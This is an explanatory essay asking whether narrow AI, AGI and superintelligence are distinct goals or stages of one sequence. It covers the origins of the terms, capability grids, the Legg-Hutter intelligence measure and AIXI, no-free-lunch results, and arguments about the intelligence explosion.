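# Narrow AI, general AI and superintelligence: distinct goals or stages of one sequence?

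## The three categories and the claim of one sequence

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the attempt to make machines do things that people need their minds to do. Writers commonly sort these machines, real and imagined, into three categories. Narrow AI (ANI) is a system for one task or a small set of tasks, however good it is at them. The chess program Stockfish, for example, outplays every human but can do nothing else. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a system at roughly human level across most cognitive tasks. A single program might handle an office's correspondence, learn bookkeeping from a textbook and help a colleague plan a difficult conversation, each about as well as an ordinary person would. Superintelligence (ASI) is a system that far exceeds humans across virtually all domains. Such a system might do better physics than all the world's physicists, and better law and diplomacy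 as well.

Popular accounts usually present narrow AI, AGI and superintelligence as successive stages. Readers can easily conclude that everyone who works on AI is moving through these stages toward superintelligence. Whether that is right depends partly on what the terms mean, and the terms come from different people who were arguing about different things.

### Where the terms came from

The idea of superintelligence is the oldest of the three. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, the British statistician Irving John Good (1965) defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that "can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design better machines, and Good expected an "intelligence explosion" to follow. He had little interest in stopping at the human level.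 B. V. Bowden had said on British television in 1962 that there was no point in building a machine as intelligent as a man, since it is easier to make human brains by the usual method. Good agreed that a machine with only ordinary intellectual ability would be uneconomical, but he thought that if engineers could build one, they could probably build an ultraintelligent one for about double the money.

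Good had already sketched a ladder of machine intelligence in *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (1962). He proposed to begin with a machine that had the latent intelligence of a small lizard. At many times the expense, engineers could go on to a baby, and for a small percentage more to "the baby Newton", whom they would educate and then ask to design a successor. Unlike the modern sequence, Good's ladder left out narrow programs, and its stages were all general intelligences that differed in power. Computers already played draughts at the time, yet he described his lizard as "totally unable to play draughts".

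A second pair of terms, weak and strong AI, sounds like narrow and general AI but means something different. In *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, the philosopher John Searle (1980) used "weak AI" for the view that computers are a powerful tool for studying the mind, and "strong AI" for the view that a suitably programmed computer really has a mind. He accepted the weak view and argued against the strong one with a thought experiment. A person who knows no Chinese sits in a locked room, follows English rules for matching Chinese symbols, and hands out answers that pass for a native speaker's. Because the person still doesn't understand Chinese, Searle concluded that a computer running the same program wouldn't either.

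Searle's argument does not depend on how many kinds of task a program can do. His main target was a program by Roger Schank and colleagues at Yale that answered questions about simple stories, such as whether a man ate the burnt hamburger a restaurant had served him. The program was very narrow, yet supporters of strong AI claimed that it understood the stories. Conversely, a machine might do every office job and, on Searle's view, understand nothing. Writers still confuse his distinction with the one between narrow and general AI. *Keep the Future Human* (2023), an essay against building AGI, lists "weak AI" as a related term for narrow AI. *Strong Artificial Intelligence*, an article from Marine Corps University Press, goes further and treats strong AI, AGI and superintelligence as the same thing.

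The phrase "artificial general intelligence" first appeared in *Nanotechnology and International Security* (1997), a paper Mark Gubrud of the University of Maryland wrote for a conference on molecular nanotechnology. Gubrud warned that self-replicating factories and AI-run military production would destabilise relations between roughly equal powers. *Position: Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023) reproduces his definition of AGI as systems that rival or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed, reason with general knowledge, and can stand in for a human mind in essentially any industrial or military operation.

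Few computer scientists noticed Gubrud's paper. Shane Legg, later a co-founder of DeepMind, and the researcher Ben Goertzel brought the term into their field from 2001, and by Goertzel's account they learned of the paper only afterwards. They used the term to mean a machine that can do the cognitive tasks people can typically do. It appealed partly because psychologists already spoke of "general intelligence", and partly because some researchers were frustrated with the field's direction. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell explains in Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where's the Finish Line?* (2024) that they felt projects such as Deep Blue, the computer that beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov, had drawn the field away from its original aim of broadly capable machines. Joanna Bryson, who was working in AI at the time, remembers the term as a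 pejorative that split the field into people doing meaningful work and everyone else.

Writers usually credit the term "narrow AI" to the inventor Ray Kurzweil, whose book The Singularity Is Near (2005) applied it to systems that perform one specific function. The philosopher Nick Bostrom popularized the term "superintelligence", which he defined in 1998 as an intellect smarter than the best human brains in practically every field, including scientific creativity, general wisdom and social skills.

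It is not certain who first arranged the abbreviations ANI, AGI and ASI in a sequence, but all three were in use by 2013. That year the documentary maker James Barrat published *Our Final Invention*. Its opening pages, reprinted by AbeBooks, follow an AI that passes the human level ("AGI") and two days later is a thousand times more intelligent than any human ("ASI"). Scientific American's review of the book, also titled *Our Final Invention*, gave "ANI" and "AGI" as researchers' labels and placed superintelligence beyond them. Tim Urban, author of the blog Wait But Why, popularized the full sequence. In January 2015 he described three "calibers" of AI and a revolution that runs from ANI through AGI to ASI. That June the Future of Life Institute, a think tank concerned with risks from AI, recommended Urban's series as "a perfect primer for the layperson" in a notice by Melody Guan (2015).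 The business school site Knowledge at Wharton later relayed his three steps to managers.

TechTalks' *The truth about the AI alphabet soup (ANI, AGI, ASI)* complains that corporate and government presentations keep opening with the ladder, which it calls a "false continuum" that matches no specific technologies and no actual path of work from ANI to ASI. That is a fair complaint about the ladder as a description of research. But most of the article rests on the assertion that AGI and superintelligence are as fictional as griffins and unicorns. Even if they were, that would not show that the categories are in the wrong order.

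### Breadth and skill

The step from narrow AI to AGI is an increase in generality, meaning that the system can do more kinds of task. The step from AGI to superintelligence is mainly an increase in skill. George Musser (2026) points out in *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent* that generality and skill are separate variables. A pocket calculator is superhuman but narrow. The first large language models, programs that learn to predict the next word of a text, were general even though they were barely articulate.

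Morris and colleagues, a Google DeepMind group that includes Legg, drew up a grid with separate scales for skill, which they call performance, in the rows and breadth in the columns. The grid also has a level zero for things that are not AI, such as calculator software. Their placements of actual systems are approximate and date from September 2023.

| Skill | Standard of comparison | Narrow | General |
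|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Emerging | An unskilled human, or somewhat better | SHRDLU, an early rule-based program | ChatGPT, Gemini |
| 2. Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri, Alexa | None yet |
| 3. Expert | At least the 90th percentile | Grammarly, DALL-E 2 | None yet |
| 4. Exceptional | At least the 99th percentile | Deep Blue, AlphaGo | None yet |
| 5. Superhuman | All humans | Stockfish, AlphaZero, AlphaFold | Superintelligence: none yet |

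On this grid, the three categories are different sorts of thing. Narrow AI is a whole column. AGI is a range of levels in the other column, and authors disagree about where it begins. Morris and colleagues match most earlier definitions to the competent level, but OpenAI's to the exceptional one. Superintelligence is a single cell in the corner.

The cell beside it fits the ladder poorly. It contains AlphaFold, which predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from its chemical sequence. AlphaFold does this better than the world's top scientists, so it has the highest possible grade for skill, but on the ladder it is on the bottom rung with a smart speaker. The grid's two definitions also don't favour either route to the corner: a developer might broaden a system first and improve it afterwards, or start from great skill in one domain and add others. Morris and colleagues do, however, write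 of a "path to AGI" and report a common prediction that progress runs towards greater generality.

A system's grade on the grid is the minimum level it reaches on most tasks, so a general system may do much better at some of them. The group judged the chatbots of 2023 "competent" at short essays and simple coding but only "emerging" at most other tasks.

With only two columns, the grid is crude about breadth. *Towards Building Specialized Generalist AI with System 1 and System 2 Fusion* (2024) inserts a middle column, "broad", for diverse tasks across several domains. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, drop the two-way division altogether and grade generality in five steps above a null value:

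1. One specific task, such as a single game, with no transfer even to close neighbours. AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go, is here.
2. A family of closely related tasks. A Waymo self-driving car is here, because driving is a bundle of tasks.
3. Several domains that call for different abilities, such as language and logic. ChatGPT-3.5 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, chatbots of 2022 and 2024, are here.
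4. The majority of human cognitive domains.
5. The entire suite of human cognitive tasks.

This scale is an improvement because it can show that Waymo's car and AlphaGo differ in breadth, which the two-column grid cannot. But it still depends partly on skill. The lower steps require "mastery" and the higher ones require that the agent "operate successfully", and neither phrase comes with a threshold, so someone who sets a low standard will rate a system as very general. The fifth step also stops at what humans do. Superintelligence is not a sixth step, because it differs from AGI in how well it performs. Morris and colleagues take a slightly different view. A superhuman system might also do things that no human can, such as communicating with animals, in which case great skill would bring extra breadth.

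Neither scheme comes with a list of tasks. Morris and colleagues say they have not settled which tasks count or what share of them a system must pass, though they guess the share is very high but below 100%. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) observes that the party claiming to have AGI usually chooses the tasks and can add or remove some afterwards. DeepMind's follow-up, *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026), acknowledges that existing tests miss parts of human cognition and lack robust comparisons with human performance. Fortune (2026) still called the term "stubbornly amorphous".

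### Which humans?

Both upper categories are defined by comparison with people, and the definitions depend heavily on which people are chosen. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), another Google DeepMind report with Legg among its authors, gives the most explicit recent definitions. It defines AGI as a system at the level of the median human on most cognitive tasks. A superintelligence reliably outperforms, on virtually all tasks, groups of tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who work on a single problem for ten years, and it does the work perhaps ten times faster. Each group is about as large as a whole research field or the workforce of a large corporation.

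The experts in this comparison may use only the technology and learning available in 2010. Without a fixed date, the standard for "better than humans" would rise as people's tools improved. In the extreme case, humans could match a superintelligence at anything by building one and asking it. The group also considered calling a system superintelligent once human help no longer improved its results. They decided against it, partly because that standard might be much higher still and partly because it suggests, wrongly in their view, that people would be obsolete.

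This definition differs from the grid's, although both came from the same company. Morris and colleagues would call a machine a superintelligence if it beat every individual physicist, lawyer and engineer but lost to the physics profession working together. Genewein and colleagues would place that machine somewhere between AGI and superintelligence.

The bar for AGI has a similar but less obvious problem. Genewein and colleagues equate their median human with the "competent" level of the grid. But Morris and colleagues take their percentiles only from adults who have the skill in question, so they would grade English prose against people who are literate and fluent in English. Suppose that 20 adults in a town of 1,000 can write software. The median adult in the town cannot program, so a system could match that adult without writing any code. The median programmer is better at programming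 than about 990 of the 1,000. The two standards nearly coincide for everyday reasoning but differ widely for programming, surgery planning, or reading Arabic, so a system could be an AGI by one standard and fall well short by the other.

### Four claims in one

Someone who calls the three categories one developmental sequence is making at least four claims.

- The order claim: narrow AI, AGI and superintelligence arrive in that order. A superintelligence that appeared with no merely human-level general system before it would count against this.
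- The dependence claim: developers can reach each category only by way of the one before it. A way round would count against it, for example a collection of specialised superhuman systems that together covered nearly every domain although none of them was general.
- The single-scale claim: all intelligent systems have a place on one line from less to more intelligent. Pairs of systems that each beat the other over large areas, with no principled way to weigh those areas, would count against it.
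- The shared-endpoint claim: different developers and states are moving towards the same final kind of system. Developers or states that had the means to pursue that system and steadily spent their money on something else would count against it.

The claims are easy to confuse, but they need separate evidence. A technology that depends on another must come after it, but it can also come after without depending on it. For example, electric bulbs came after gas lamps, but nobody made the bulb by improving the lamp.

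Part of the order claim is also true by definition. A machine that outperforms everyone at nearly everything is at least as good as the median person at most things, so a superintelligence also qualifies as AGI. The definitions don't settle whether a distinct human-level system comes first or, if it does, how long it precedes superintelligence. A purely human-level system may never exist. Genewein and colleagues expect the first AGI to be superhuman at many tasks, since current models already are, and Goertzel told Musser that "the human level is an arbitrary point".

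Some opponents of the single-scale claim reject its premise. The psychologist Alison Gopnik told Scientific American that there is no such thing as general intelligence, artificial or natural, because different problems need different abilities, which can interfere with each other. Young children, for example, learn quickly and flexibly, but their fast-changing minds make them poor long-term planners. If machines face similar trade-offs, it will often be impossible to say which of two machines is more intelligent without specifying the task.

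A shared "endpoint" can mean three things. The first is a mathematical limit. Genewein and colleagues use the word this way for Universal AI, a theoretical agent that no computer can run and that real systems can only approximate. Such a limit exists whether or not anyone is trying to approach it. The second is a common design, like the tube and pair of wings that airliner makers have ended up with in much the same form. The third is a finish line in a contest between states. Morris and colleagues, for example, warn that the first nation to achieve superintelligence may gain a substantial military advantage.

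Each of these needs its own evidence, because two states could race for the same advantage with quite different machines, and two friendly laboratories could converge on one design without racing. A race also need not have a winner. Gubrud, writing mainly about nanotechnology, expected several powers to arrive at about the same time. In 1962, Good imagined that America and Russia would build the first two great machines, which would meet at a summit conference and decide to merge. He wanted the merged machine to be under the control of the United Nations.

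A stage is something a technology passes through whether or not anyone wants it to, while a goal is something that someone chooses. Good saw both human-level AI and chess programs as at most stages, and he thought chess programs were justified because they shed light on artificial intelligence without being too hard to write. Legg and Goertzel made general intelligence a goal. A biologist who uses AlphaFold wants to understand a protein and need not care whether the program is a step towards anything. The same work can be both a stage and a goal. Bryson notes that many of the narrow projects that the AGI label made look frivolous, such as teaching computers to play games, later helped to advance machine intelligence in general.

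The distinction between goals and stages matters most for superintelligence. *Keep the Future Human* calls on people to "close the gates" to AGI and superintelligence and to build alternatives, including competent systems that stay narrow and controllable. This proposal makes sense only if superintelligence is a goal people can reject, not a stage AI will reach whatever they decide.

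## Formal theory: one scale and its upper limit

Mathematics can test the single-scale claim more directly than the other three. Anyone who places AGI between narrow AI and superintelligence needs a quantity that is low for a chess program, higher for a person and much higher for a superintelligence. Computer scientists have one serious candidate for that quantity, and they have also proved most of its flaws.

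### The Legg-Hutter score

*Universal Intelligence* (2007), by Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, proposes a single scale for intelligence. Legg had helped to spread the term AGI, and Hutter, a computer scientist, had already worked out a theory of an ideal learning agent. They condensed psychologists' definitions of intelligence into an agent's "ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments", then expressed each part of that phrase mathematically.

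In their set-up, an agent and an environment take turns: the agent sends an action, and the environment sends back an observation and a reward. In one example, the agent guesses how many heads will come up when the environment tosses two coins, and it wins the coins if it is right. If the coins are fair, the best policy is to guess one head every time. If they are heavily biased, an agent that learns from the results will switch to guessing zero or two. Almost any game, exam or job can be described this way, provided that someone can specify what counts as success.

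An agent's score is a weighted sum of its performance in every such environment:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over all environments μ in E

- π is the agent, a rule that turns the history so far into the next action.
- μ is one environment, a rule that turns the history so far into probabilities for the next observation and reward.
- E is the set of all environments that a computer program can describe and whose rewards never add up to more than 1.
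- V(π, μ) is the total reward that agent π can expect in environment μ, a number from 0 to 1.
- K(μ) is the complexity of the environment: the length, in bits, of the shortest program that describes it on one fixed computer, the "reference machine".
- 2^(−K(μ)) is the environment's weight. Each extra bit of program halves it, so a 10-bit environment has a weight of 1/1,024 and a 20-bit environment has a weight of about one in a million.
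- Υ(π) is the result, the Legg-Hutter score.

Legg and Hutter weighted the environments for two reasons. There are infinitely many environments, so they could not count them all equally. They also wanted to reward the use of Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. For example, nearly everyone continues the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10. The formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also gives the first four numbers, but its fifth is 58. On an intelligence test, 58 is a wrong answer, although nothing in the data rules it out.

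Narrow systems score badly under these weights. Suppose the shortest description of chess takes 1,000 bits. Perfect chess would then add at most 2^(−1000) to a program's score, a number with about 300 zeros after the decimal point. A crude learner that gains an extra hundredth of the reward in one 10-bit environment adds about 0.00001, which is vastly more. Legg and Hutter therefore rank Deep Blue below a simple program that keeps a table of which action has brought the most reward after each observation. A program that also remembers its previous action generally scores higher, and one that plans two rewards ahead scores higher still. They describe this as comparing agents "on a single scale".

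The score also involves a choice about how to weigh early rewards against late ones. Imagine one agent that quickly finds a way to earn 0.9 per round, and another that explores for 80 rounds at an average of 0.2 and then earns 1 per round. After 100 rounds the first leads by 90 to 36, but after 1,000 rounds the second leads by 936 to 900. Which agent is more successful depends on the weighting. Legg and Hutter didn't want a definition of intelligence to include such an adjustable setting, so they limited the total reward in each environment to at most 1, which makes the balance between early and late rewards part of the environment itself.

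### AIXI as the endpoint

AIXI, the ideal agent from Hutter's earlier theory, has the highest possible Legg-Hutter score. It starts by treating every computable environment as a hypothesis about where it is, with the same weights of 2^(−K(μ)) that the score uses. After each observation it shifts weight towards the hypotheses that predicted the observation well. It then considers all possible futures, computes the average reward for each course of action under the weighted hypotheses, and takes the first step of the best one. The Legg-Hutter score is exactly this average reward, measured from the start, so no agent can beat AIXI's score. This is true by construction, because Legg and Hutter derived the score from the equations for AIXI, and so it isn't a discovery about intelligence.

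Genewein and colleagues, who include Legg and Hutter, describe a continuum of intelligence whose upper limit is AIXI, which they also call Universal AI. AGI is a region somewhere along this continuum, and superintelligence is a region much further on. They like this approach because it doesn't require exact thresholds. If intelligence is a continuous quantity, a superintelligence only has to score much higher than a median human.

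However, no computer can run AIXI, because no program can work out the complexity of every environment. Engineers can only approach it from below, though in principle they could come as close as they liked. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, prove that a machine with enough of AIXI's opening moves stored in a table would score almost as high, since rewards in the distant future add very little to the score. But nobody can compute that table, and the known brute-force approximations need very rapidly growing computing power for steady gains. Genewein and colleagues compare the theory to thermodynamics, which doesn't immediately provide a recipe for a modern engine. Practical tests can also only approximate the score, because, as Legg and Veness (2011) note in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, a program can only converge on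 its value in the limit.

AIXI, at the top of this scale, has the best average performance, but an agent that starts with knowledge of a particular task can beat it at that task. Bill Hibbard's *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) gives the example of self-driving cars. Nobody would want to ride in one operated by AIXI, which starts out knowing nothing about roads, but Google's driving system would do worse than AIXI in environments unrelated to driving. Genewein and colleagues likewise write that a large neural network may outperform AIXI on a limited set of benchmarks, but that AIXI eventually wins as the set grows broader, provided it has seen all the same training data.

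I think a more serious difficulty for the ladder is that nobody knows where people stand on the scale. Legg and Hutter expected a person to do well in very simple environments, but they wondered whether some learning algorithms might outscore us, because much of the human brain is specialised for the human senses. The score also covers all computable tasks, most of which nobody will ever face, whereas Genewein and colleagues define AGI and superintelligence in terms of tasks that people care about. They say that they do not use the score literally and that it could be restricted to tasks of "current and future human interest", but that a strict restriction would invalidate many of AIXI's guarantees. The continuum with a proven endpoint may therefore not be the one on which people would place AGI and superintelligence.

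### No free lunch

Critics often argue that the "no free lunch" theorems make general intelligence impossible. Suppose a learner sees three pictures labeled yes or no and has to guess the label of a fourth. If every pattern of labels is equally likely, the fourth label is yes half the time whatever the first three were, so every method of guessing is right half the time. In 1996, David Wolpert proved more generally that every learner gets 50% of unseen cases right, averaged over all possible yes-or-no classification problems. In *The Relativity of AGI*, Majumdar (2026) uses such results to argue that nobody can define "general learning" without first specifying which tasks are likely.

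The theorem is correct, but it assumes a world of pure noise. Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023), in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*, make this precise using the same notion of complexity as Legg and Hutter. The chance that any program can shorten a random string of bits by 21 bits or more is below one in a million. Real data, by contrast, have patterns and compress well. Goldblum and colleagues also showed that different kinds of data share some of this structure. They took tables of data on subjects such as advertising clicks and airline delays, rearranged them as images, and fed them to neural networks designed for pictures. The networks found regularities in the tables even though the tables had no spatial structure. The researchers also found that language models, even untrained ones with random settings, favoured simple number sequences over complex ones.

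Another no-free-lunch theorem, which does not assume that all problems are equally likely, shows that every learner does badly on some problem that another learner solves perfectly. So no learner can be best at everything, but the theorem does not rule out one that is better than people at everything people do.

Legg and Hutter answer Wolpert's theorem by pointing out that they do not weight environments equally. That is right, but if all learners tie under equal weights, any lead one has over another comes from the choice of unequal weights, so a defender of the scale must justify that choice. Goldblum and colleagues' results provide part of the justification. They support giving simple problems more weight than random ones, but they do not single out the exact weights in the Legg-Hutter score. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports judging intelligence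 by performance in many environments, but rejects Occam's razor as the basis for the weights.

### The choice of reference machine

Even someone who accepts Occam's razor has to decide what counts as simple. K(μ) is the length of the shortest program for environment μ on the reference machine, so a machine with a built-in command for chess makes chess very simple. The choice of machine hardly matters for many purposes, because any universal computer can run another's programs through an interpreter, and changing machines therefore alters complexity by at most the interpreter's length. But the Legg-Hutter score uses complexity as an exponent when weighting environments, so an interpreter of only 20 bits can change an environment's weight by a factor of about a million.

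Jan Leike's thesis, *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), explains that changing the machine adds at most a constant number of mistakes when an ideal predictor works on a computable sequence. No such guarantee exists for agents that act, because an agent that never tries an action never learns what it would have earned, whereas a predictor learns the right answer whatever it guessed.

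Leike and Hutter use this gap to turn the scale upside down. The construction is simple:

1. Take AIXI, built for some ordinary reference machine, and note its first action.
2. Design an environment in which that action leads to zero reward for ever ("hell") and any other first action leads to the maximum reward for ever ("heaven").
3. Choose a new reference machine on which this environment is so simple that it carries 99.9% of the weight.

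On the new scale, the old AIXI scores at most 0.001, and every agent that starts with a different action scores at least 0.999. By a related argument, every program, even one that does nothing, scores almost the maximum on some reference machine. Each machine's own AIXI still gets the top score on that machine, but it can be among the worst agents on another. Leike and Hutter conclude that the score, which Hutter helped invent, is "entirely subjective".

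The best reply is that these machines are contrived, and Leike and Hutter themselves call them unnatural. In 2007, Legg and Hutter acknowledged that changing the reference machine can reorder agents, but they expected the effect to be minor for highly intelligent agents as long as the machines were simple. That may well be true, but nobody has managed to define a natural machine. One researcher tried to rank machines by how easily they simulate one another, and found that the calculation does not converge. Another idea is to allow only machines with short interpreters to and from some standard machine, but then someone has to choose the standard. This rule would also exclude fewer contrived machines than one might hope. By Leike and Hutter's figures, a machine strongly biased towards one behaviour may need only about ten extra bits to run the original machine's programs. The interpreter in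 the other direction has to include a description of the favoured behaviour, but that description is short if the behaviour is simple, such as doing nothing.

### Does "human-level" name a point?

In *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, the philosophers Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) argue against the scale without using this formalism. They define intelligence as the capacity to use information to achieve goals in environments, which is close to Legg and Hutter's informal definition. To turn that into a number, one would have to sort all cognitive work into types of task, decide how much each type matters, measure performance on each, and combine the results. Suppose one way of doing this, Model X, yields an intelligence of 3.56 for some system. They argue that there will always be a Model Y that is about as plausible and yields a very different figure.

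For example, system A might be excellent at languages and mathematics but poor at practical planning, while system B is mediocre at all three families of tasks.

| System | Languages | Mathematics | Planning | Equal weights | Weights 0.2, 0.2, 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 95 | 90 | 20 | 68.3 | 49 |
| B | 60 | 60 | 60 | 60 | 60 |

With equal weights, A is ahead. If planning gets more weight and languages and mathematics split the rest equally, B overtakes A when planning reaches about 45% of the total. So if B is a typical person, A is above "human level" when planning has less than that weight and below it when planning has more, and the two systems' abilities don't determine which weight is right.

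A weighted average also needs a unit for measuring how far apart systems are. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, a 2026 post on a forum for effective altruists, points out that test scores can usually rank systems but cannot show how large the gaps between them are. Everyone agrees that the footballer Zinedine Zidane was better than an average professional, who is better than a child in a playground, but there is no unit for measuring the two differences. Suppose examiners replace the planning test with one on which A gets 50 and B still gets 60. B is still the better planner, but under the weights that previously favoured B, A now wins by 67 to 60.

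Chilson and Schwitzgebel make two further objections to "human-level". The first is that the standard shifts, as it did when people stopped regarding chess as a pinnacle of intellect once machines had mastered it. The second is that it is parochial, since humans cannot compute a hundred digits of pi in their heads and nearly all our plans would fail in the deep sea or in interstellar space. These objections are weaker. Setting a date, as Genewein and colleagues do, stops the standard from shifting, and someone who wants to know whether machines can do human work has a good reason to compare them with humans.

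Majumdar reaches a similar conclusion by formal means. On this account, a claim that a system is an AGI has to specify a family of tasks, how likely each task is, a measure of performance, and a budget of time, computing power and other resources. The system qualifies if it meets nine conditions, including breadth, transfer of learning between tasks, and robustness to small changes. The proof that the verdict depends on the mix of tasks is almost trivial, because a system can pass if all the weight is on a task it does well but fails if all the weight is on a task it does badly.

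Majumdar also claims that an arbitrarily small change in the mix of tasks can stop a system from qualifying as an AGI, but the proof requires a change larger than the failure rate that the definition allows. If the definition allows failure on 5% of tasks, and a system fails on none of its current ones, more than 5% of the mix has to change before the system fails the test of breadth.

The best reply to all these critics is that a purpose can justify weights that would otherwise be arbitrary. Statisticians who measure inflation weight bread against rent according to what households buy. Similarly, an employer deciding whether a program can replace a bookkeeper can weight each task by how much of a bookkeeper's time it takes, which makes "human-level bookkeeper" a fairly definite standard. But this reply justifies a separate scale for each purpose, so it doesn't support the claim that there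 is a single scale.

### Better at everything

Some comparisons do not depend on the weights. A system C that scores 97, 92 and 65 beats A by 2, 2 and 45 points and B by 37, 32 and 5. C's overall lead over each system is a weighted average of these differences and cannot be less than the smallest of them, so C beats A by at least 2 points and B by at least 5. The units also matter less. A new planning test might change the size of C's lead, but C still comes first as long as the test keeps the three systems in the same order.

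One of Majumdar's own theorems supports the same point. Under the least favourable weights, a system's average equals its score on its worst task. Majumdar takes this to show that there is no AGI independent of the mix of tasks. But a system can fail under some mix only if it scores below the pass mark on at least one task. C's worst score is 65, so if the pass mark is 60, C passes under every mix.

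This suggests that superintelligence is better defined than AGI. If a machine is better than people at everything, it is more capable than people on any weighting, so Chilson and Schwitzgebel's Model X and Model Y will give the same result. The same would hold for an AGI that was at least as good as the median person at everything. But the usual definitions require only "most" tasks for AGI and "virtually all" for superintelligence, so both allow exceptions.

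Exceptions matter much less when a machine has a large lead on most tasks than when it has a small one. Suppose a machine is 30 points ahead of people on most tasks and 60 points behind on the rest. It stays ahead overall as long as the exceptions carry less than a third of the total weight. If it only equalled people on most tasks, it would fall behind overall as soon as the exceptions carried any weight. So "far exceeds" does more than "virtually all" to make the definition of superintelligence clear.

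"Virtually all" is still a weak spot because it depends on how people count tasks. Suppose a machine beats people at 95 tasks on a list of 100. If someone splits each of the other five into 19 finer tasks, the machine has 95 successes and 95 failures. Deleting "virtually" would not help, at least over the full range of environments in the Legg-Hutter score. Leike and Hutter prove that no agent there is at least as good as another everywhere and better somewhere, because for any agent, one can construct an environment that rewards exactly what that agent does and punishes a rival for acting differently. A workable definition therefore has to cover only tasks of human interest, and people have to decide which those are.

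An average also counts strengths as making up for weaknesses, which they often can't do. A surgeon who confuses left and right is dangerous, however skilled. If a machine's few exceptions included something like noticing its own mistakes, many people would hesitate to call it superintelligent even if it were far ahead elsewhere. Chilson and Schwitzgebel expect some exceptions to last. They argue that as long as machines differ from us in architecture, people will probably keep some advantages, and that a mixture of superhuman abilities and odd deficits is much likelier than superiority in virtually every domain. They build on the work of the philosopher Susan Schneider, who also denies that a human-like AGI has to come first. Their prediction may be wrong, but it is about machines, so no theorem about the weights in an average can confirm or refute it.

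A machine could fully meet the definition of superintelligence without outranking every narrow system, because the definition compares it with people. It could play better chess than any human and still lose to Stockfish, unless it ran a chess program of its own. A weighting that counted only chess would then rank Stockfish higher.

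## Arguments about order: whether AGI must precede superintelligence

The definitions of AGI and superintelligence leave open whether a separate, merely human-level system has to come first. People who think it does usually rely on an argument about machines that design machines.

### The intelligence explosion

The idea predates Good's 1965 paper. Muehlhauser (2012), in *AI Risk & Opportunity*, quotes Alan Turing's 1951 view that once machines could think, "it would not take long to outstrip our feeble powers". By 1959 Good had described the mechanism he later called an intelligence explosion. He reasoned that a machine that far surpassed people at every intellectual activity would also surpass them at designing machines, and that the machines it designed could design even better ones.

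This argument starts with a machine that is already superintelligent, so it does not explain how such a machine would be developed. The usual account starts with a less capable machine. Chilson and Schwitzgebel quote a passage from Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) in which a machine reaches rough parity with a human, then parity with all of humanity combined, and finally a "strong superintelligence" far beyond that. Schneider (2024), in *From LLMs to the Global Brain*, calls the most influential version the "Standard View", in which an AGI improves itself, its successors do the same, and superintelligence soon follows.

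Good's argument is incomplete if it starts from a human-level machine, because a machine that only matches people at design will not necessarily design anything better than people can. Genewein and colleagues fill this gap by arguing that even if an AGI were no better than humans at AI research, its owners could run many copies of it at high speed. Training a human researcher takes years, but a company could probably run twenty times as many copies of an artificial one within hours by reassigning computers from other work.

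The repaired argument shows that AGI might be enough to bring about superintelligence, but not that it is necessary. Good's argument relies only on the machine's ability to design AI, so a machine that far surpassed people at that but knew nothing about law or diplomacy could start the same loop. To conclude that AGI must come first, one must also assume that designing better AI requires general ability.

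This premise has some support. A researcher has to read papers, work out why an experiment failed, write code and judge which results are worth pursuing. Good also thought that the designer of an ultraintelligent machine would need to understand more about the human brain or human thought, which is a broad subject. But Eric Drexler (2019), in *Reframing Superintelligence*, a report from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, points out that AI research consists of loosely connected tasks, such as developing training algorithms, building benchmarks and designing chips, and that "none requires universal competence". AI research is clearly broader than chess but narrower than everything people do. The premise is therefore too strong, but it is plausible that designing better AI takes a fairly broad range of abilities.

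### Four routes from AGI to superintelligence

Genewein and colleagues describe four possible paths from AGI to superintelligence. Developers could follow all of them at once, and progress on one could help the others.

The most predictable route is to scale up, with more computing power, larger models and more data. Each year, a dollar buys about 1.5 times as much computing, spending on hardware grows about 2.5 times, and better algorithms make a given amount of computing go about three times as far. Together, these multiply "effective compute" by roughly 11 a year, which the group rounds down to 10. After ten years at that rate, developers could run ten billion copies of an AI for every one they can run today, which is more copies than there are people. The main constraint is supply, because high-quality text may run out later this decade, and money, chips and energy would all have to keep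 growing. Simulations and AI-generated data might replace some of the missing text, but training carelessly on a model's own output can make the next model worse.

Researchers might also find a new paradigm. They currently train a large network to predict text, tune it in several further stages and then freeze it. Genewein and colleagues report a fairly broad consensus that this approach is not enough even for AGI, partly because a frozen model cannot keep learning. A different design might remove such limits, but nobody can forecast when researchers will find one or what new problems it will bring.

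One member of the group, Alexander Lerchner, suspects a deeper limit, the "abstraction barrier". A language model trained on as much text as today's models, but only on science from before Newton, seems very unlikely to reason its way to general relativity without the concepts of calculus or universal gravitation. If today's models are similarly limited by lacking concepts that people haven't yet invented, they may need to discover new ones from raw observations and test them against the physical world. Progress would then be no faster than experiments allow.

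Many AGIs together might form a superintelligence, just as the staff of a research institute can solve problems that no member could solve alone. They would have some advantages over human staff. For example, an AGI chief executive could talk to every employee, so the company would need fewer layers of managers. But coordination is an obstacle. Nobody knows how much copies of the same model gain from working together, and so far the gains come mostly from doing many things at once rather than from real specialisation. Errors and manipulation can also spread from one agent to the next.

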